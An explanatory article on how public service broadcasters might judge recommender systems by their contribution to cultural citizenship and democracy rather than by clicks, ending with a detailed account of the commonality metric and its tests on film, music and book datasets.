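# Measuring whether recommender systems strengthen cultural citizenship, and success metrics for public service media

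## Public service media, recommender systems and cultural citizenship

Public service media (PSM) are broadcasters and online services that have a legal duty to serve the whole public and are independent of government. They are usually publicly funded, and include the BBC in the UK, ARD and ZDF in Germany, Swedish Radio, and NPO in the Netherlands. They now reach much of their audience through websites and apps. There, a recommender system, which is software that ranks the items in a catalogue for each user, does part of the job a scheduler does for a television channel.

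Commercial platforms mostly judge recommender systems by how much people click and watch. Some media scholars want to judge them by whether they strengthen cultural citizenship, which is full membership of a society in cultural terms. A person who has it sees people like themselves represented with dignity, can keep their own culture, and shares in a common one. Researchers and broadcasters have tried to turn parts of that idea into metrics, but benefits to citizens are much harder to measure than what a system recommends.

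### What public service media promise, and who pays

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) is the alliance of public broadcasters in Europe and some neighbouring countries. According to its *Funding of Public Service Media* (2026), funding for public service media across the EBU area was €41 billion in 2024, 9% less in real terms than a decade earlier. The public contribution averaged €3.60 a month per citizen. The rest of the funding comes from advertising, sponsorship, sales of rights and other commercial income.

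Governments collect the public part of PSM funding in four main ways, according to an EBU classification used in *Primerjalna analiza modelov financiranja javnih medijskih servisov v Evropi* (2026), a comparison by the Slovenian public broadcaster RTV Slovenia. In the UK and Italy, households pay a licence fee, traditionally tied to owning a receiver. In Germany, Austria and Switzerland, every household pays a charge, whatever devices it owns. Finland and Sweden levy a dedicated PSM tax, kept separate from the general budget. In other countries, such as the Netherlands, the money comes from the state budget.

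Whoever sets a public broadcaster's funding has power over it. In Germany, an expert panel reviews the broadcasters' estimates of what they need and recommends a sum, and the state premiers then decide. In *Public service media*, a collection of international comparisons for the British Academy, Born and Lewis recommend a similar independent body for the UK, where the governing party controls the funding settlement. The BBC's licence fee income was £1.3 billion lower in real terms in 2023/24 than in 2012/13. In the EBU's *Czech media funding proposals risk undermining public service media* (2026), international media organisations warn about plans to cut and perhaps abolish the Czech licence fee. Broadcasters under this sort of pressure have to show what the money buys, and audience figures are their most readily available evidence.

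The stated purposes of public service media go beyond audience size. In 2012 the EBU's members adopted a declaration of six values: universality, independence, excellence, diversity, accountability and innovation. In the EBU's *Empowering Society*, universality includes promises to reach every segment of society, to create a public sphere in which citizens can form their own opinions, and to aim for social cohesion. Independence means freedom from commercial as well as political influence. Diversity applies to genres, views and the people who make the programmes. Accountability commits broadcasters to publish their editorial guidelines, correct mistakes and report on their choices.

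Diversity is harder to measure than reach, partly because few broadcasters have officially defined it. Sørensen (2019) reports this in *Public Service Media, Diversity and Algorithmic Recommendation*, based on interviews with developers, data scientists and project leaders at European public broadcasters between 2016 and 2019. Politicians, programme makers and audiences understand diversity differently, and the lack of a formal definition let editors accommodate these views without open conflict. A diversity metric removes that flexibility because it has to use one definition.

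### How a recommender ranks programmes

Suppose Ana has watched a crime drama, a nature documentary and a cookery show. Ben has watched the same drama and documentary, plus a political debate. Carla has watched the drama and a football match. Collaborative filtering recommends what similar users chose, so it needs a measure of how alike two people are. One simple measure divides the number of programmes both have watched by the number at least one of them has watched. Ana and Ben share two out of four, so their similarity is 0.5. Ana and Carla share one out of four, so theirs is 0.25. Each programme Ana hasn't seen gets the similarity scores of the people who watched it, so the debate (0.5) ranks above the football match (0.25) on her page.

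The system then records how Ana responds to that page and uses the data in the next round. Real systems use much larger statistical models, but they follow the same loop of learning from behaviour, predicting, sorting and recording.

The toy version has a well-known fault called popularity bias, the tendency to recommend items that are already popular. If a hundred people like Carla had watched the match and the system added up their scores, the match would score 25 and rank far above the debate, although none of those people is much like Ana. A programme that nobody has watched scores zero, so the system never recommends it.

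Content-based filtering avoids the second problem because it compares descriptions of programmes instead of users, but it depends on good descriptions. Sørensen's interviewees complained that editorial assistants often pasted the same generic text across episodes, and one system followed a satirical video about Islam with a hard debate on the same subject. Most of the nine broadcasters in the study combined the two methods. Editors also kept some control through rules for particular slots on the page and often a manual override. The automated recommendations typically sat at the bottom of the page or appeared after a video had ended.

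### Why clicks and viewing time became the measure

Engagement metrics measure user behaviour, such as clicks, viewing time or return visits. They are attractive partly because the recommender needs the data anyway, every user produces it without being asked, and it arrives within seconds. Viewing time also corrects a weakness of clicks, since a misleading title can attract clicks but won't keep many people watching for half an hour.

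The other reason is financial. Ferraro, Ferreira and colleagues (2023) point out in *Commonality in Recommender Systems* that the standard measures match how commercial platforms earn money, through subscriptions and user retention. Before launch, engineers use measures such as precision, the share of recommended items that the user chose. After launch, they track the clickthrough rate, the number of clicks divided by the number of times the system displayed an item. The team adds that even diversity measures often need a justification in terms of retention.

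All of these metrics are calculated for each user and then averaged. Two platforms could therefore have the same average clickthrough rate even if the whole country watches the same ten programmes on one and no two people watch the same thing on the other. That difference matters a great deal to a broadcaster with a duty of cohesion.

Public broadcasters adopted these measures along with the software. Sørensen's interviewees knew their organisations had objectives other than clicks, but found it difficult and controversial to define indicators for social cohesion or public value. They used their figures mainly within the development team to compare algorithms, and managers paid far more attention to broadcast ratings. The interviews ended in 2019, and several broadcasters have since built their own measures.

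### Cultural citizenship

The idea that citizenship is a set of rights won over time owes much to the British sociologist T. H. Marshall, who divided it into three elements in *Citizenship and Social Class* (1950). Civil rights, such as free speech, property and access to justice, are tied to the courts, and Marshall placed their formative period in the eighteenth century. Political rights, to vote and to hold office, are tied to parliament and local councils and took shape in the nineteenth. Social rights came in the twentieth, through schools and social services, and range from a minimum of economic security to the right "to share to the full in the social heritage". Marshall's account therefore included culture, but as a single heritage that everyone should be able to share.

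Later theorists asked whose heritage that was. The anthropologist Renato Rosaldo developed the term "cultural citizenship" from the late 1980s, in work with Latino communities in the United States, and called it a "deliberate oxymoron". Miller (2011), in *Cultural Citizenship*, explains that the phrase joins sameness to difference, since minorities claim full membership of the wider society while keeping their own identity. Rosaldo's co-researcher William Flores describes a case from San Jose, California, where in 1979 undocumented Mexican parents were afraid that registering their children for school would lead to deportation. Activists wrote a short play about it, recruited parents and children as actors, and performed it in parks and after mass. For Flores (2003), in *New Citizens, New Rights*, cultural citizenship is this process of claiming space and rights.

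The sociologist Jan Pakulski described cultural citizenship as a set of rights that a society owes its members: to be symbolically present, to have dignified representation, and to maintain and pass on a distinct identity. This version is much closer to what a media organisation can supply. Ferraro and colleagues adopt it and call it a fourth stage of citizenship after Marshall's three, but Miller counts cultural citizenship as the third zone, alongside the political and the economic.

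Miller (2001), in *Introducing … Cultural Citizenship*, asked whether people can refuse the group that others place them in and say "Please don't include me". The same question applies to any metric that sorts programmes or viewers by culture, since somebody has to choose the categories.

Georgina Born, an anthropologist at University College London and a co-author of the 2023 paper, argues that a pluralist society needs common experience and common identities as well as recognition of difference. A recommender can provide one without the other. A personalised system might find every film by a Turkish-German director and recommend them only to people who already watch such films. Those viewers would get some recognition, but the rest of the country would not see the films. A system that puts the same Hollywood hit on every page provides common experience without recognition. Ferraro and colleagues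 explain why both are necessary by citing the cultural theorist Stuart Hall, who argued that the quality of life of minorities depends on the whole society knowing more about their experience.

This is a plausible argument from political theory, but it is not a finding about audiences. It also leaves out much of what Flores described. A recommender can show a community's stories to other people, but the parents in San Jose organised, performed and made demands, which a recommender cannot do for anyone.

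### Four kinds of audit

An audit is a systematic check of what a recommender does, by its operator or by outsiders. The cheapest kind doesn't need a platform. Researchers take a stored dataset of, say, a million film ratings, hide some of each user's ratings, train several algorithms on the rest and compare the resulting recommendation lists. They use the hidden ratings to measure how well each algorithm predicted people's choices. But nobody in the dataset saw those lists, so researchers can't tell from this how people would have responded to them.

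Log analysis uses records of which items the platform displayed, in what position, and what the user did next. Only the operator holds these records, so outsiders depend on its cooperation. Logs also provide weak evidence about causes. If people who were shown more recommended documentaries also watched more documentaries, the recommendations may have caused the extra viewing, or the system may have been responding to a taste they already had.

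An A/B test assigns users at random to different versions of a recommender system, so any difference in behaviour too large to be chance comes from the version. The result still depends on what the operator chose to record, and operators usually choose engagement metrics because they are already available.

Researchers without internal access can set up test accounts with scripted viewing histories and save the pages those accounts receive, or ask volunteers to share their own data. Both methods work even when the operator would rather not be examined. However, scripted accounts don't fully reproduce how real people use a service, and volunteers are rarely typical users.

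### From the catalogue to the citizen

For example, a documentary about Sami reindeer herders can contribute to cultural citizenship through a Swedish platform only if it is in the catalogue, the recommender shows it high enough on the page for people to notice, and some of them watch it. If enough people from different parts of society watch it, it becomes a shared experience. It may then change something in its viewers, such as what they know about the Sami, or whether a Sami viewer feels that the country's television includes them.

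If the platform shows the film to 500,000 people and 4% press play, it has 20,000 viewers. If 18,000 of them already follow Sami affairs, the film has reached 2,000 other people. The 500,000 figure measures exposure, meaning what a system shows users, rather than what they watch or how it affects them.

The usual mistake is to measure an early link and name the result after a later one. Social scientists treat this as a question of construct validity, or whether a measure captures the concept it is named after. At one broadcaster Sørensen studied, the system would offer two other genres after two videos of the same genre. The interviewee called this "simplistic" because genre may not indicate diversity, since a drama and a documentary can take the same view of the world. The same question applies to the commonality metric, which scores how far every user becomes familiar with categories that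 editors have chosen but may not capture familiarity.

Burke, Adomavicius and colleagues (2025), in *De-centering the (Traditional) User*, draw a similar line between methods. Researchers can count the items of a given type in a recommendation list from the system's own output, but to learn what users think of the list they need surveys or other user studies. The four kinds of audit reach different distances along the chain:

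| Kind of audit | In the catalogue | Shown | Watched | Shared by many | Changed in people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay on a stored dataset | Yes, for that dataset | Simulated lists only | Past choices only | Overlap between simulated lists | No |
| Log analysis | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, on that platform | No |
| A/B test | Yes | Yes | Yes, including the system's effect | Partly | Only with a survey or similar added |
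| Observation from outside | The public part | Yes, for the accounts observed | Only from volunteers' data | A rough estimate | Only with a survey of volunteers |

A/B tests are marked "partly" in the table because they usually assign users individually. If a broadcaster gives 5% of its users a page of common programmes, most of their colleagues and neighbours are in the other 95%, and hardly any of them will have seen the same film. The test therefore never creates the shared experience in question. Assigning whole towns to one version or the other would come closer, but would leave far fewer units to compare.

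## The argument for judging public service media by their effect on democracy

In *Measuring Commonality in Recommendation of Cultural Content* (2022), Ferraro, Ferreira and colleagues wrote that public service principles require "alternative success metrics" that capture a broadcaster's effect on democracy and the public sphere, the space where citizens discuss shared concerns. The phrase comes from *The Public Service Media and Public Service Internet Manifesto* (2021), a book edited by the media scholar Christian Fuchs and Klaus Unterberger, head of public value at ORF, the Austrian public broadcaster.

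### Where the demand for new metrics comes from

Fuchs started in late 2019 with a survey that asked people to imagine ideal media, the reforms they would make as head of a public broadcaster, and the media of 2030. Of the 818 people who opened it, 141 completed it. Fuchs and Unterberger had advertised it on academic mailing lists, among students and journalists, and in science fiction groups on Facebook, so the answers don't represent public opinion, and Fuchs didn't claim they did. One respondent imagined a future in which people judged PSM only by their benefits to society, not by the size of their audience. The organisers then invited 82 scholars and broadcasting professionals to a two-month online debate. Four of them, including Fuchs and Unterberger, wrote a summary that became the first draft of the Manifesto, which they launched in June 2021.

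The sentence about success metrics appears in the summary, in a list of hopes for 2040, but not in the adopted Manifesto. A separate item in the summary is that PSM should address people's "role as citizens and not just their role as consumers". Ferraro and colleagues combined the two ideas into one demand. The Manifesto uses the blunter phrase "citizens, not consumers".

The same person is both a consumer, who chooses for themselves, and a citizen, who also has a stake in decisions that bind everyone and in how other people fare. Someone who never watches children's television may still want their country to have it, and viewing figures do not measure that wish. There is nothing wrong with wanting to watch a thriller on a Friday night, so the distinction is easier to defend when it does not rank the citizen above the consumer.

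The Manifesto also claims, without offering evidence, that commercial platforms endanger democracy by tailoring content to individual tastes and dividing people instead of giving them common spaces. Van Es (2017) noted in *An Impending Crisis of Imagination* that data had not yet confirmed the "filter bubble", the idea that personalisation shuts people inside their own opinions. The case for new metrics does not depend on the Manifesto's claim about commercial platforms.

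### The argument in steps

Neither the summary nor the Manifesto sets out the reasoning formally. It can be put like this:

1. The remit of PSM includes goods that belong to a society as a whole, such as a shared public debate and the recognition of minorities.
2. Engagement metrics add up, or average, the choices of individual users.
3. The total can rise while the shared goods decline.
4. So a broadcaster that judges itself only by the total can fail at its remit without noticing.

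The conclusion is that PSM also need measures of what happens across the whole population.

Total viewing can rise while shared viewing falls, as an invented example shows. A Dutch platform has ten viewers, one of whom speaks Frisian, a minority language. In the first week everyone sees the same page. Eight people watch an hour-long national drama, and four people, including the Frisian speaker, watch a half-hour documentary in Frisian. Two of those four also watch the drama. In the second week the platform personalises each page. Everyone now watches 90 minutes, mostly of programmes that suit them and that nobody else is watching, so total viewing rises from 10 hours to 15. Three people still watch the drama, and only the Frisian speaker watches a documentary in Frisian.

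| | One page for everyone | Personalised pages |
|---|---|---|
| Total viewing time | 600 minutes | 900 minutes |
| Viewers of the drama | 8 | 3 |
| Viewers of the Frisian documentary | 4 | 1 |
| Pairs of viewers with a programme in common | 33 of 45 | 3 of 45 |

Ten people form 45 possible pairs. In the first week the drama connects 28 of them and the documentary connects 6. One pair shares both programmes, so 33 pairs are connected in total. An engagement report would record the second week as a 50% improvement, and all ten viewers might agree, since each of them got more of what they like. None of them has lost anything they would complain about, so a satisfaction survey would not reveal the change either.

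The example shows only that this can happen. Personalisation could also have the opposite effect, by finding the documentary viewers that no single page would have reached. The two shared goods can conflict. If all ten people watched only the drama, all 45 pairs would have a programme in common, but the Frisian documentary would have no viewers.

A similar conflict appears in research on real broadcasters. *Public Service Media in the Age of Platforms* (Johnson, Bruun and colleagues, 2025) studied ten broadcasters in six countries, using 81 interviews and a comparison of streaming homepages with prime-time television in November 2023. Fiction, entertainment and documentaries dominated the part of the homepage that users see without scrolling, while the broadcasters largely left news and current affairs to their traditional channels. The programme director of the Danish broadcaster TV 2 said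 that 10% of the content on its streaming service accounted for 90% of the viewing. The team concluded that pursuing a large audience was displacing programmes for smaller ones. That supports the worry about minority programmes, but concentrating on a few big hits may well increase shared viewing, which the study didn't measure.

The argument shows that a broadcaster with a collective remit should look at collective facts, such as how many people from different groups saw the same programme. It doesn't show that those facts amount to an effect on the viewers, though the phrase "impact on democracy" suggests one.

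### Older versions of the argument

The idea that a broadcaster should do more than satisfy demand is about as old as broadcasting. John Reith, who ran the BBC from 1922 to 1938, believed it should lead public taste as well as follow it. Van Es describes how the media historian Paddy Scannell compared British public broadcasting to the sower in the parable, who scatters seed everywhere and expects nothing back. Broadcasting this way is economically wasteful, but it let everyone follow events that only a few could attend, and mixed schedules led viewers to programmes they would not have looked for. Van Es warns against romanticising the period, since the BBC was already dividing its listeners in 1945 and 1946, when it launched the Light Programme and the Third Programme.

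Commercial competition changed how public broadcasters saw their audience. In 1991 the media scholar Ien Ang argued that they had once relied on ideas about how they ought to address the public, but came to rely on ratings in the 1980s. As a result, they began to treat citizens as customers. Van Es suggests that recommender systems may be the latest stage of this process, because their designers mostly assume the aim is to give users what they want.

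Georgina Born and the Polish media scholar Karol Jakubowicz adapted the argument to societies with many minorities. In 2006, Born argued for combining common experience with recognition of difference. According to Ferraro and colleagues, Jakubowicz argued in 2007 that PSM should serve social cohesion and be a forum where different communities could meet. Their 2022 paper also credits him with a phrase about advancing "cultural citizenship and the needs of the digital society". The same words appear in the 2021 book without citing him, so it isn't clear who wrote them first.

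The 2021 summary added the request for metrics. This is a significant departure from Ang, who thought that reliance on audience measurement was part of what had gone wrong.

### Who decides what citizens need?

A viewer could reasonably ask why anyone else should decide what is good for them, since in the example they chose their programmes freely and watched for longer. Riemann (2025), in *A Compass to Navigate the Audience?*, cites a 2007 argument by the media policy scholar Richard Collins that the public may not always be able to judge its own needs. If so, somebody has to judge for it, in practice editors, officials or researchers. Reith's critics called this paternalism, and the charge applies equally to a metric that rewards a platform for showing people films they didn't ask for.

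A personalised page reflects other people's aims as well as the viewer's own choices. Van Es distinguishes between users who select for themselves and systems that select for them, by criteria the users don't know and often can't influence. Makers of televisions and other devices also appeal to choice, or "user sovereignty", when they oppose rules that would guarantee public broadcasters a visible place on the screen. But according to Johnson and colleagues, these companies' commercial deals with streaming services often determine what users see first.

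Measuring what people watch also doesn't force them to watch anything, since a platform can count how many people saw the Frisian documentary without changing the page. Paternalism becomes an issue when the platform changes the page to improve the count, and then the degree matters. VRT, the public broadcaster of Flanders in Belgium, has a mandate to develop a "taste-broadening" algorithm. It gives each user a score from 0, for someone who watches only one kind of content, to 100, for someone who watches the full range. The recommendations still follow the user's preferences, with a gentle push beyond them that few people would call coercion.

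The best reply to the charge of paternalism is that people are citizens as well as consumers. They have views about what kind of media their country should have, and a broadcaster can ask them. Two respondents to Fuchs's survey suggested how. One wanted a representative sample of the population to supervise programming for a single term of a few years and to collect the opinions of citizens "as opposed to listeners". Another wanted citizens' assemblies around the country to write the broadcaster's mandate. If citizens set the aims, a metric that tracks those aims isn't paternalist, even if some viewers dislike the results. The objection remains strong against metrics whose categories come only from experts, such as the commonality metric. The Manifesto mentions public hearings but doesn't say whether they would set such aims.

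### Programmes that nobody watches

Reach itself has democratic value, because a programme can inform only the people who watch it. Riemann cites Murschetz and colleagues, who argue that content can create public value only if people know about it and use it. For this reason, the German broadcaster ZDF starts its measurement system with usage. Broadcasters also need a mass audience for political support, because people who never use a service have little reason to pay for it.

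The 2021 texts accept this. The debate summary rejects the idea that PSM should retreat to programmes the market won't make, and insists that they also offer entertainment and sport. The Manifesto envisions PSM that reach most of the population, including less educated people, minorities and people who avoid the news. So the dispute is about which reach figure to use. Total viewing time counts someone who watches for ten hours ten times as much as someone who watches for one. The share of people in each social group who watch at least once counts both equally, and shows which groups are missing.

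Total viewing figures can hide a programme's growing appeal to young people, as they did with *Mare Fuori*, RAI's Italian drama set in a juvenile prison in Naples. Johnson and colleagues report that its average audience fell from 1.6 million for the first season, in 2020, to 1.2 million for the second, while its share of viewers aged 15 to 34 rose from 7.4% to nearly 13%. Netflix added both seasons in June 2022, and they stayed in its Italian top ten for 18 weeks. RAI then released the third season first on its own streaming service, where it passed 163 million streams. A broadcaster that looked only at total viewers might have dropped the series after two seasons.

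A programme can also be popular and affect public life but lose money. In the UK, ITV's drama *Mr Bates vs the Post Office*, about sub-postmasters whom the Post Office wrongly accused of theft, provoked debate in Parliament and brought users to ITV's streaming service. ITV says that the drama lost money because its subject was so specific to British society.

### Flattering measures and the "neoliberal trap"

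Broadcasters that choose how to measure their own contribution to democracy will be tempted to choose measures on which they do well. ORF, where Unterberger works, has published its own criteria. *Fast Forward* (2024), which Unterberger co-edited, describes ORF's output under five quality dimensions and 18 categories "to prove how ORF fulfills its Public Service Mission". In a booklet on quality control that Unterberger signed, ORF calls its own system "a benchmark for Europe". It makes sense for a broadcaster to publish such material when politicians are questioning its funding, but a test must be able to show failure, and ORF's stated purpose is to prove success.

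Johnson and colleagues found a similar tendency in the larger markets with less specific regulation, where broadcasters tended to conflate social impact with popularity. Channel 4 in the UK, for instance, promoted the dating show *Married at First Sight* as distinctive because of its LGBTQ+ representation. VRT's contract with the Flemish government is more demanding, since it requires the broadcaster to measure the direct social impact that viewers attribute to its programmes. For *Godforsaken*, a documentary about abuse in the church, the criteria included whether it had provoked political debate and made difficult subjects easier to discuss. That is much closer to what the 2021 summary described. But viewers' opinions are an imperfect measure of a programme's impact, since people who liked a documentary may overestimate how much it changed.

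Outside evaluators could correct for some of this if they had the data, but at present they mostly don't. Johnson and colleagues report that login walls prevent archives from saving the streaming pages, that personalisation makes it hard to know what users see, and that broadcasters don't routinely offer a public data interface to their catalogues. They recommend transparent metrics and methods that allow independent evaluation.

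The media scholars Manuel Puppis and Christopher Ali warn of a different kind of mismeasurement, a "neoliberal trap", which Riemann describes as the uncritical adoption of market-based performance criteria. "Neoliberal" refers here to the belief that public institutions should work like businesses in a market. A broadcaster under pressure to justify its funding points to its audience figures, and to improve them it makes programmes like those of its commercial rivals. Its critics then ask why the public should pay for something the market already supplies, so the broadcaster has weakened its own case for funding.

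Puppis and Ali, like other scholars, want value-specific measures as an alternative to market thinking. However, Riemann cites research by D'Arma and Gransow which suggests that when managers use "public value" only to defend the organisation, it becomes another tool for running it from above and reinforces the market thinking it was meant to resist. A single democracy score for managers could easily have the same effect. Academics are not neutral judges of this either. According to the essay *Neoliberalism and Public Service*, scholars of PSM tend to defend it and are quick to adopt new concepts such as public value.

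PSM still have reason to measure their success. Formal tests of public value usually apply to new services before launch, and Riemann points out that this leaves everyday evaluation of existing programmes to commercially driven audience data. Clicks and viewing time are collected automatically, so a broadcaster that refuses to build other measures will in practice rely on them.

### What a hostile government could do with the score

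Ratings have a political advantage because a count of viewers is harder for a minister to dispute than a claim that a programme strengthened democracy. A minister under investigation by a broadcaster could argue that the investigation did not strengthen democracy. If funding depended on that judgment, a government could punish critical journalism and claim to be protecting the public sphere.

Poland shows how contested such claims can be. From 2016 a coalition led by the Law and Justice party created a National Media Council, made political appointments to the management of the public broadcaster TVP and controlled its funding. International organisations complained of propaganda. After the coalition lost the 2023 election, the new government took over TVP and put it into liquidation, and the conservative opposition accused it of political interference in turn. TVP staff told Johnson and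 colleagues that political control had discouraged innovation. Some had considered removing the TVP name from the streaming service because so many people distrusted it. According to the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung's *Losing Its Aura?*, public broadcasters in the UK have also faced "ongoing pressure from hostile governments".

Two safeguards would help. A body independent of both the government and the broadcaster could do the measuring, much as Germany already has an expert panel review what its broadcasters need. The measures could also avoid judging content. For example, they could count the regions where people watched the same debate, which doesn't depend on who won it, whereas rating how "constructive" the debate was would invite interference. A government with enough votes can still replace an independent body, and Poland's government created a new one to suit itself. But it captured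 TVP without any democracy score. The main danger is tying money or appointments to the score, which is a separate decision from whether to measure.

### When a measure becomes a target

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is usually summarised as the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If the Dutch platform in the example had to ensure that at least half of all pairs of viewers had a programme in common, it could start the national drama automatically whenever anyone opened the app and count one minute as a view. All 45 pairs would then have a programme in common, although most of the viewers would not have chosen to watch it. The platform could also raise the figure for Frisian documentaries by making them shorter and removing anything controversial, and nobody would need to act in bad faith to do either.

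Collins identified a related problem, which is that aims that are easy to count tend to crowd out those that are hard or impossible to count. Writers on public value call this "hitting the target but missing the point", a phrase that Riemann traces to Horner, Blaug and Lekhi (2006) and to Karmasin (2011). VRT's taste score could have this problem, because every user in Flanders could score 100 by sampling each category without any two of them watching the same programme.

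Viewing time is also vulnerable to Goodhart's law, and platforms have used it as a target for years. Autoplay and cliffhangers exist partly to increase it. The law therefore gives no reason to prefer engagement metrics to democratic ones. It does justify using several measures that are hard to manipulate at the same time, revising them, and keeping some out of contracts and bonuses. If a platform also recorded how many people finished a drama and asked a sample what they remembered, it would quickly see when autoplay was inflating viewing time.

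### What the Manifesto specifies

A researcher could quantify some of the Manifesto's aims for PSM, but the Manifesto doesn't define a metric, set a threshold or name anyone to do the measuring. The left-hand column below paraphrases its contents, and the other two show how much work would remain to turn them into metrics.

| Aim in the Manifesto | A possible measure | What somebody would still have to decide |
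|---|---|---|
| Reach the majority of the population | Share of residents who use a service each month | How much use is enough |
| Reach minorities, less educated people and people who avoid the news | The same share within each group | How to define the groups and who may collect the data |
| Make people feel represented | A regular survey | Which answers count as success |
| Use algorithms that reflect the diversity of the public | Share of recommendations in each category | Who chooses the categories |
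| Advance cultural citizenship | None that is obvious | What the term means and how to establish cause |

Other requirements concern the process. The Manifesto calls for "public service algorithms" that are open source and transparent and that make recommendations without advertising or surveillance. An auditor could check most of this by inspecting the code and the organisation, without learning whether the recommendations benefit anyone. The Manifesto also calls for documented and evaluated value for money, under public control. The earlier debate summary also included an external evaluation process, which is missing from the adopted text.

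One of the aims, privacy, makes the others harder to measure. The Manifesto calls for platforms to store as little data about users as possible and says they have no need to monitor use. But counting pairs of viewers who have watched the same programme requires records of who watched what, and measuring reach among minorities requires information about ethnicity, language or religion that many people would prefer not to give to a broadcaster. Volunteer panels could supply some of this data. Another option is to examine only what the recommender puts on each page, which requires no record of what users do next.

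## The commonality metric for films, music and books

To calculate commonality, a researcher needs the ranked list a recommender produced for each user and the labels editors put on the catalogue, but no record of what anyone watched afterwards. Two computer scientists, Andres Ferraro and Fernando Diaz, developed the metric over a year of discussions with two media scholars, Gustavo Ferreira and Georgina Born. Ferraro and colleagues introduced it in a short 2022 conference paper, with a test on films. Their extended 2023 paper added music and books and changed the last step of the calculation. A journal version, *Measuring Commonality in Recommendation of Cultural Content to Strengthen Cultural Citizenship*, followed in 2024.

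The team took its principles from public service media but wrote for designers of recommender systems in general. Neither the 2022 nor the 2023 tests used a broadcaster's data.

### How familiar one user becomes with a category

Editors choose categories of work that deserve a wider audience, such as West African films or films by women, and label every item in the catalogue that belongs to one of these categories. The metric is then calculated using these labels and a guess about how far down a list people look.

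The guess comes from an established measure for search engines. Ana looks at the first film on her page, and after each film she either moves on to the next or stops. The probability that she moves on is called the patience parameter, written γ (gamma). If γ is 0.9, she always sees the first film, sees the second with a probability of 0.9 and the third with a probability of 0.81. On average she sees ten films.

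Ana's familiarity with a category is the share of its films that she sees, averaged over all the places where she might stop. The probability that she stops at rank k is (1 − γ) × γ^(k − 1). For each k, the team takes the fraction of the category's films that appear in the first k places, a quantity known as recall, and weights it by that probability. A film at rank r counts at every stopping point from r onwards, and Ana reaches rank r with a probability of γ^(r − 1). On a long list, the weighted average therefore reduces to a short sum:

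familiarity = (γ^(r₁ − 1) + γ^(r₂ − 1) + …) / N

Here r₁, r₂ and so on are the positions of the category's films on Ana's list, and N is the number of films in the category.

Suppose the catalogue contains four West African films. Ana's list has one of them at rank 1 and another at rank 3, and the other two are too far down to matter. Her familiarity is (1 + 0.81) / 4 = 0.4525. If the four films filled the top four places, it would be 0.86, the highest possible score for a category of four.

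That ceiling falls as the category grows. If there were 100 West African films, no list could score above 0.1, because Ana sees only about ten films. Most fairness metrics don't have this property, because they measure the category's share of the list. If two of the first three films on Ana's list are West African, their share of the list is the same however many the catalogue contains, but her familiarity is 0.4525 if the catalogue has four West African films and 0.018 if it has 100.

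Recall is a strange standard for a large category. Someone who has seen ten of 100 West African films probably knows more about West African film than someone who has seen one of two, but the first person's recall is 0.1 and the second's is 0.5.

### Why the metric multiplies users

The commonality of a category is the probability that every user becomes familiar with it. The metric takes each user's familiarity as a probability and multiplies these probabilities together, just as ½ × ½ gives the chance of two heads in two coin tosses.

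If three users each have a familiarity of 0.4, the commonality is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.064. If their familiarities are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.05, it is only 0.02, although their average is higher (0.45 against 0.4). Multiplying the familiarities limits how much one well-served user can make up for a neglected one. Raising the third user from 0.05 to 0.10 would double the score, but raising the first from 0.80 to 0.85 would add only about 6%. This suits the principle of universality, because a broadcaster that doesn't serve some people at all fails in its duty to serve everyone, however well it serves the rest.

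With many users, the product becomes extremely small. The film dataset has 6,040 users, and if each had a familiarity of 0.1, the commonality would be 10⁻⁶⁰⁴⁰. Standard computer arithmetic can't represent numbers that small and rounds them to zero. The team therefore uses the logarithm, which is −6,040 in this case and ranks systems in the same order.

The logarithm also depends on the number of users. If the service doubled its users and treated the new ones exactly like the old ones, the figure would fall to −12,080. Dividing it by the number of users and undoing the logarithm gives the geometric mean, which is 0.1 in both cases. Ferraro and colleagues noted in 2023 that commonality is equivalent to a geometric mean of recall. That version would be much easier for a broadcaster to publish and explain.

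### Combining the categories

In 2022 the team averaged commonality across all the categories. This works badly when the categories differ in size. Suppose one category has four films and another has 100, and each gets the best possible treatment for all 6,040 users. The first has a commonality of about 10⁻³⁹⁶ and the second about 10⁻⁶⁰⁴⁰. The average is in effect half the first number, so a system could ignore the 100 films entirely without visibly changing its score.

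The 2023 paper replaced the average with Borda's method, which comes from the study of voting. Each category ranks the competing systems by commonality, with 1 for the best, and the system with the lowest total wins. Here is an invented contest:

| System | Place in a category of 4 films | Place in a category of 50 | Place in a category of 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
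| B | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |

System A would probably win on the average, because the smallest category decides it. System B wins under Borda's method.

Borda's method ignores how far apart the systems are, as the team acknowledges. It also can't score a system on its own. To check whether its recommender had improved since last year, a broadcaster would have to rank the two versions against each other, and their totals would change if it added a third. Ferraro and colleagues hope to track commonality over time, for which the separate logarithm for each category would be more useful than the Borda total.

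### The three datasets

| | Films | Music | Books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | MovieLens, a film-rating site | Last.fm, a music-tracking service | LibraryThing, a site for cataloguing books |
| Users | 6,040 | 18,711 | 7,279 |
| Items | About 3,900 | 28,341 | 37,232 |
| Categories | 16 | 10 | 9 |
| Systems compared | 21 | 12 | 21 |

The film categories were 11 regions outside Europe and North America, female directors, independent films, films in languages other than English, and two groups that Ferraro and colleagues identified by the keywords "LGBT" and "transgender". For music, they used eight regions, female artists and non-binary artists. The book categories included Africa, Latin America, the environment and independent publishing. The film and book rankings came from an earlier study by other researchers, but the team trained the 12 music systems itself. In 2022 they reported "more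 than twenty" film systems in one place and twenty in another. The number 21 in the table is an inference from the published correlations, which fit 21 systems for both films and books.

All of these tests replay stored data, so a score describes what people would have encountered if their browsing had matched the model.

### Does commonality measure something new?

Commonality would be redundant if it always ranked systems in the same order as an existing metric. The team checked this with Kendall's τ (tau), which is the share of pairs of systems that two metrics put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A value of 1 means identical rankings, −1 means reversed rankings, and 0 means the two shares are equal.

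| Existing metric | What it rewards | Films, 2022 | Films, 2023 | Music, 2023 | Books, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NDCG | Items the user liked, near the top of the list | −0.45 | −0.21 | 0.45 | 0.07 |
| α-NDCG | Liked items that cover several categories | −0.53 | −0.06 | 0.51 | 0.25 |
| KL divergence | Equal exposure for each category | Not tested | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.06 |
| EILD | Lists whose items differ from one another | Not tested | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
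| EPD | Items unlike those the user already rated | Not tested | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.76 |

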